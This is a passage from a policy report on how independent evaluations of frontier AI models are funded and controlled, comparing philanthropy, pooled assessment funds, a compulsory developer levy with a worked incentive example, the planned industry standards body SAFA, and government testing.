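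When philanthropy funds an evaluation, the developer no longer pays for it but still chooses the evaluator and controls access. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient. METR has since raised enough to suggest that such funding may be sufficient for a well-known evaluator, but it still seems unpredictable for smaller ones.

### Pooled funds and levies

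Developers already have a small pooled fund. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It gives grants for research, such as developing new tests, but does not pay for regular examinations of its contributors. The initial sum was about a seventh of what METR raised in six months of 2026. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, initially ran the fund independently, but an independent manager reliably protects the fund's independence only if the contributors can't replace it.

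Koivula and Tlaie proposed a much larger AI Assessment Fund. They worked at the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, two organisations concerned with severe AI risks. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million, so four companies would provide $40 million to $200 million. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund.

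The fund, not the companies, would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, which would also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors pooling money. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

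In principle, this design deals with three of the four powers. Its weakness is that companies join voluntarily. A fund that depends on its members can't easily punish one of them for retaliating, because that member can leave and take its money with it.

A legislature could make the payments compulsory. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect corporate auditors. Listed companies pay for the board in proportion to their market value, but each still chooses and pays its own auditor. A similar levy on AI developers would cost less than a full assessment fund and would pay for the repeat checks that California's IVO law lacks.

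American drug regulation shows how companies can keep some influence over a fee they are required to pay. Manufacturers have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates review-time targets with the industry before each renewal. A levy on AI developers would be less exposed to this kind of influence if it had no expiry date.

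### A $100 million levy

Suppose four developers have yearly revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion, and a law makes each pay 0.1% into a fund. They contribute $50 million, $30 million, $15 million and $5 million, for a total of $100 million. The fund buys 20 reports a year at $4 million each, five on each developer. It assigns each report at random to one of five qualified evaluators and has a different evaluator repeat two of them. The 22 evaluations cost $88 million, which leaves $12 million for administration. Each evaluator can expect to be assigned four of the 20 reports, one on each developer, and to receive $16 million for them.

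A developer can no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract, because the draw does not depend on past findings. The re-checks also make leniency risky. If re-checks catch softened reports 60% of the time, and the fund then excludes the evaluator for a year, softening a report costs the evaluator an expected 0.1 × 0.6 × $16 million, or $960,000.

But suppose developers can still turn an evaluator away, say on security grounds. Each refusal costs the evaluator one report a year, or $4 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of refusal by 50 percentage points, publishing it has an expected cost of $2 million, about twice the expected cost of softening it. An evaluator that cared only about money would soften the report, even though the developer neither chose nor paid the evaluator.

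The fund could respond by re-checking one report in four. Softening a report would then have an expected cost of $2.4 million and would no longer be profitable. But five re-checks would cost $20 million, leaving nothing for administration. It would be cheaper to let developers refuse an evaluator only if someone outside the company agreed that the evaluator was a security risk.

The 60% figure is probably optimistic. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as an evaluation broadens from one model to a system of many agents. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree, and the fund would find it hard to punish anyone for that. The levy also doesn't address job offers. An evaluator's employee who hoped to join a developer might gain from a lenient report, while the evaluator paid the penalty.

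Developers could undo the fund's other protections by controlling its board, which would decide which evaluators qualified, what they examined and how much a report could cost. If votes were proportional to contributions, the largest developer would have half of them and would need only one ally for a majority. A board with an independent majority would be better, provided the developers did not select the independent members. If contributions were voluntary, the largest developer might not need votes, since it could threaten to withdraw half the money.

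Making payment compulsory removes that threat, but a levy at a fixed rate still gives the fund a small financial stake in the developers' success. If a critical report delayed a product and cost the largest developer 10% of its revenue, the fund would lose $5 million. A law could avoid this by fixing the total collected and letting only each developer's share vary.

### The developers' standards body

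OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that OpenAI confirmed the joint effort in September 2026. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

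The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who published a more demanding version in July. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body with government backing, industry funding and a board made up mostly of independent technical experts. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, models would have to pass them to enter the US market. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Hassabis argued that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power.

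The government's role then shrank. CNN's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly considered an agency like FINRA under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against the idea. By late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had apparently not launched it by early December.

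李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the fullest account of SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided how membership would work, whether SAFA would test models itself, or how it would divide testing with CAISI. They did not expect to include Meta or most developers of freely available models in the first round.

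The planners' list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, though the planners had not contacted everyone on it. If Barnes accepted, she would be advising a body set up by the companies METR examines. METR would have to treat this as a conflict of interest, even if she took no pay.

FINRA is a misleading comparison for the SAFA plan as it stood in September. FINRA's members pay for it, but most brokers who deal with the public must join, and the SEC supervises it and has to approve most of its rules. SAFA would also be funded by industry, but without the mandatory membership and government supervision that make FINRA hard for its members to ignore. Its accreditation of auditors could still be useful, especially if it excluded weak ones. But the developers that paid for SAFA would have some influence over which auditors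 anyone could hire.

Smaller companies fear the opposite, that SAFA would be strict with outsiders. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Hassabis's version would have exempted start-ups and academic systems, which partly answers this objection, but Cohere might be too established to qualify. Senator Bernie Sanders had a different objection, that voluntary industry standards could not replace binding international rules.

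### Pressures that come with government money

When the government tests a model, the developer no longer pays the tester and, if the law allows, no longer chooses it. Taxpayers have no reason to want a lenient report, but ministers and officials may want one to help a domestic company beat a foreign one, or to avoid blame for a danger they failed to notice.

People in the industry doubt that CAISI has the expertise and funding to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A developer that calls a public tester too weak may have lobbied for the low taxes or light rules that keep it weak, but the criticism can still be correct.

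Official tests can be secretive too. CNN reported that the White House lets developers submit models for review up to 30 days before release but has not published which models qualify or how the review works. The public therefore can't tell whether the government found a problem, or whether it treated two companies alike. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) bases its case for independent standard-setting and auditing on a similar distrust of a regulator that the White House controls. According to TechCentral, the sudden shutdown in June of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, showed companies that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. Some critics thought Hassabis's plan would only make it easier for Washington to do this again.

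International bodies face this pressure too. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, observe that governments appoint the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Tucker and colleagues compare the AI panel with the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The AI panel has named its donors, which include Germany, Japan and Spain, but has not published the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they object that naming donors does not manage their influence. The same objection applies to evaluators that list their supporters without saying how much each one gave.

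### What each side prefers

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can deny it future work | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | Developer | Developer | Developer | Depends on the contract; Anthropic may approve new evaluators' reports |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Developer, with the evaluator's consent | Developer, through access; donors, through grants | Evaluator, usually subject to redactions |
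| Proposed assessment fund | Developers, jointly | Fund | Fund; developers too, if they can refuse access | Unclear |
| Levy in the example | Developers, by law | Fund, at random | Developers, if they can refuse access | Depends on the law |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | Government | Legislature, through budgets; developers, where access is voluntary | Government, often with limits on secrets |
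| SAFA | Developers | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Anthropic wants pooled or public funding eventually, while OpenAI and Google have put more effort into a body like FINRA. All three have good reasons to want a common system, which would spread the cost, bind their rivals and make federal decisions easier to predict. Meta would rather leave each company responsible for its own products, which suits a developer that expects common standards to reflect its competitors' practices.

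Safety advocates don't object to developers' money as such. Koivula and Tlaie would take most of their fund's budget from the companies, and the Forum's conditions for embedded evaluation permit payment as long as it doesn't depend on the findings. Advocates care more about who controls the money and whether a developer can withdraw. They would therefore have good reason to prefer a compulsory levy to SAFA, even if both raised the same amount from the same companies.

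Direct payment will probably spread first, whatever either side prefers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that on 3 December the signatories of the White House accord agreed to "hire an external auditor" by the end of the month. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Four weeks is long enough to hire a consultancy but not to set up a fund, so Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, may well start with auditors they chose and paid themselves.
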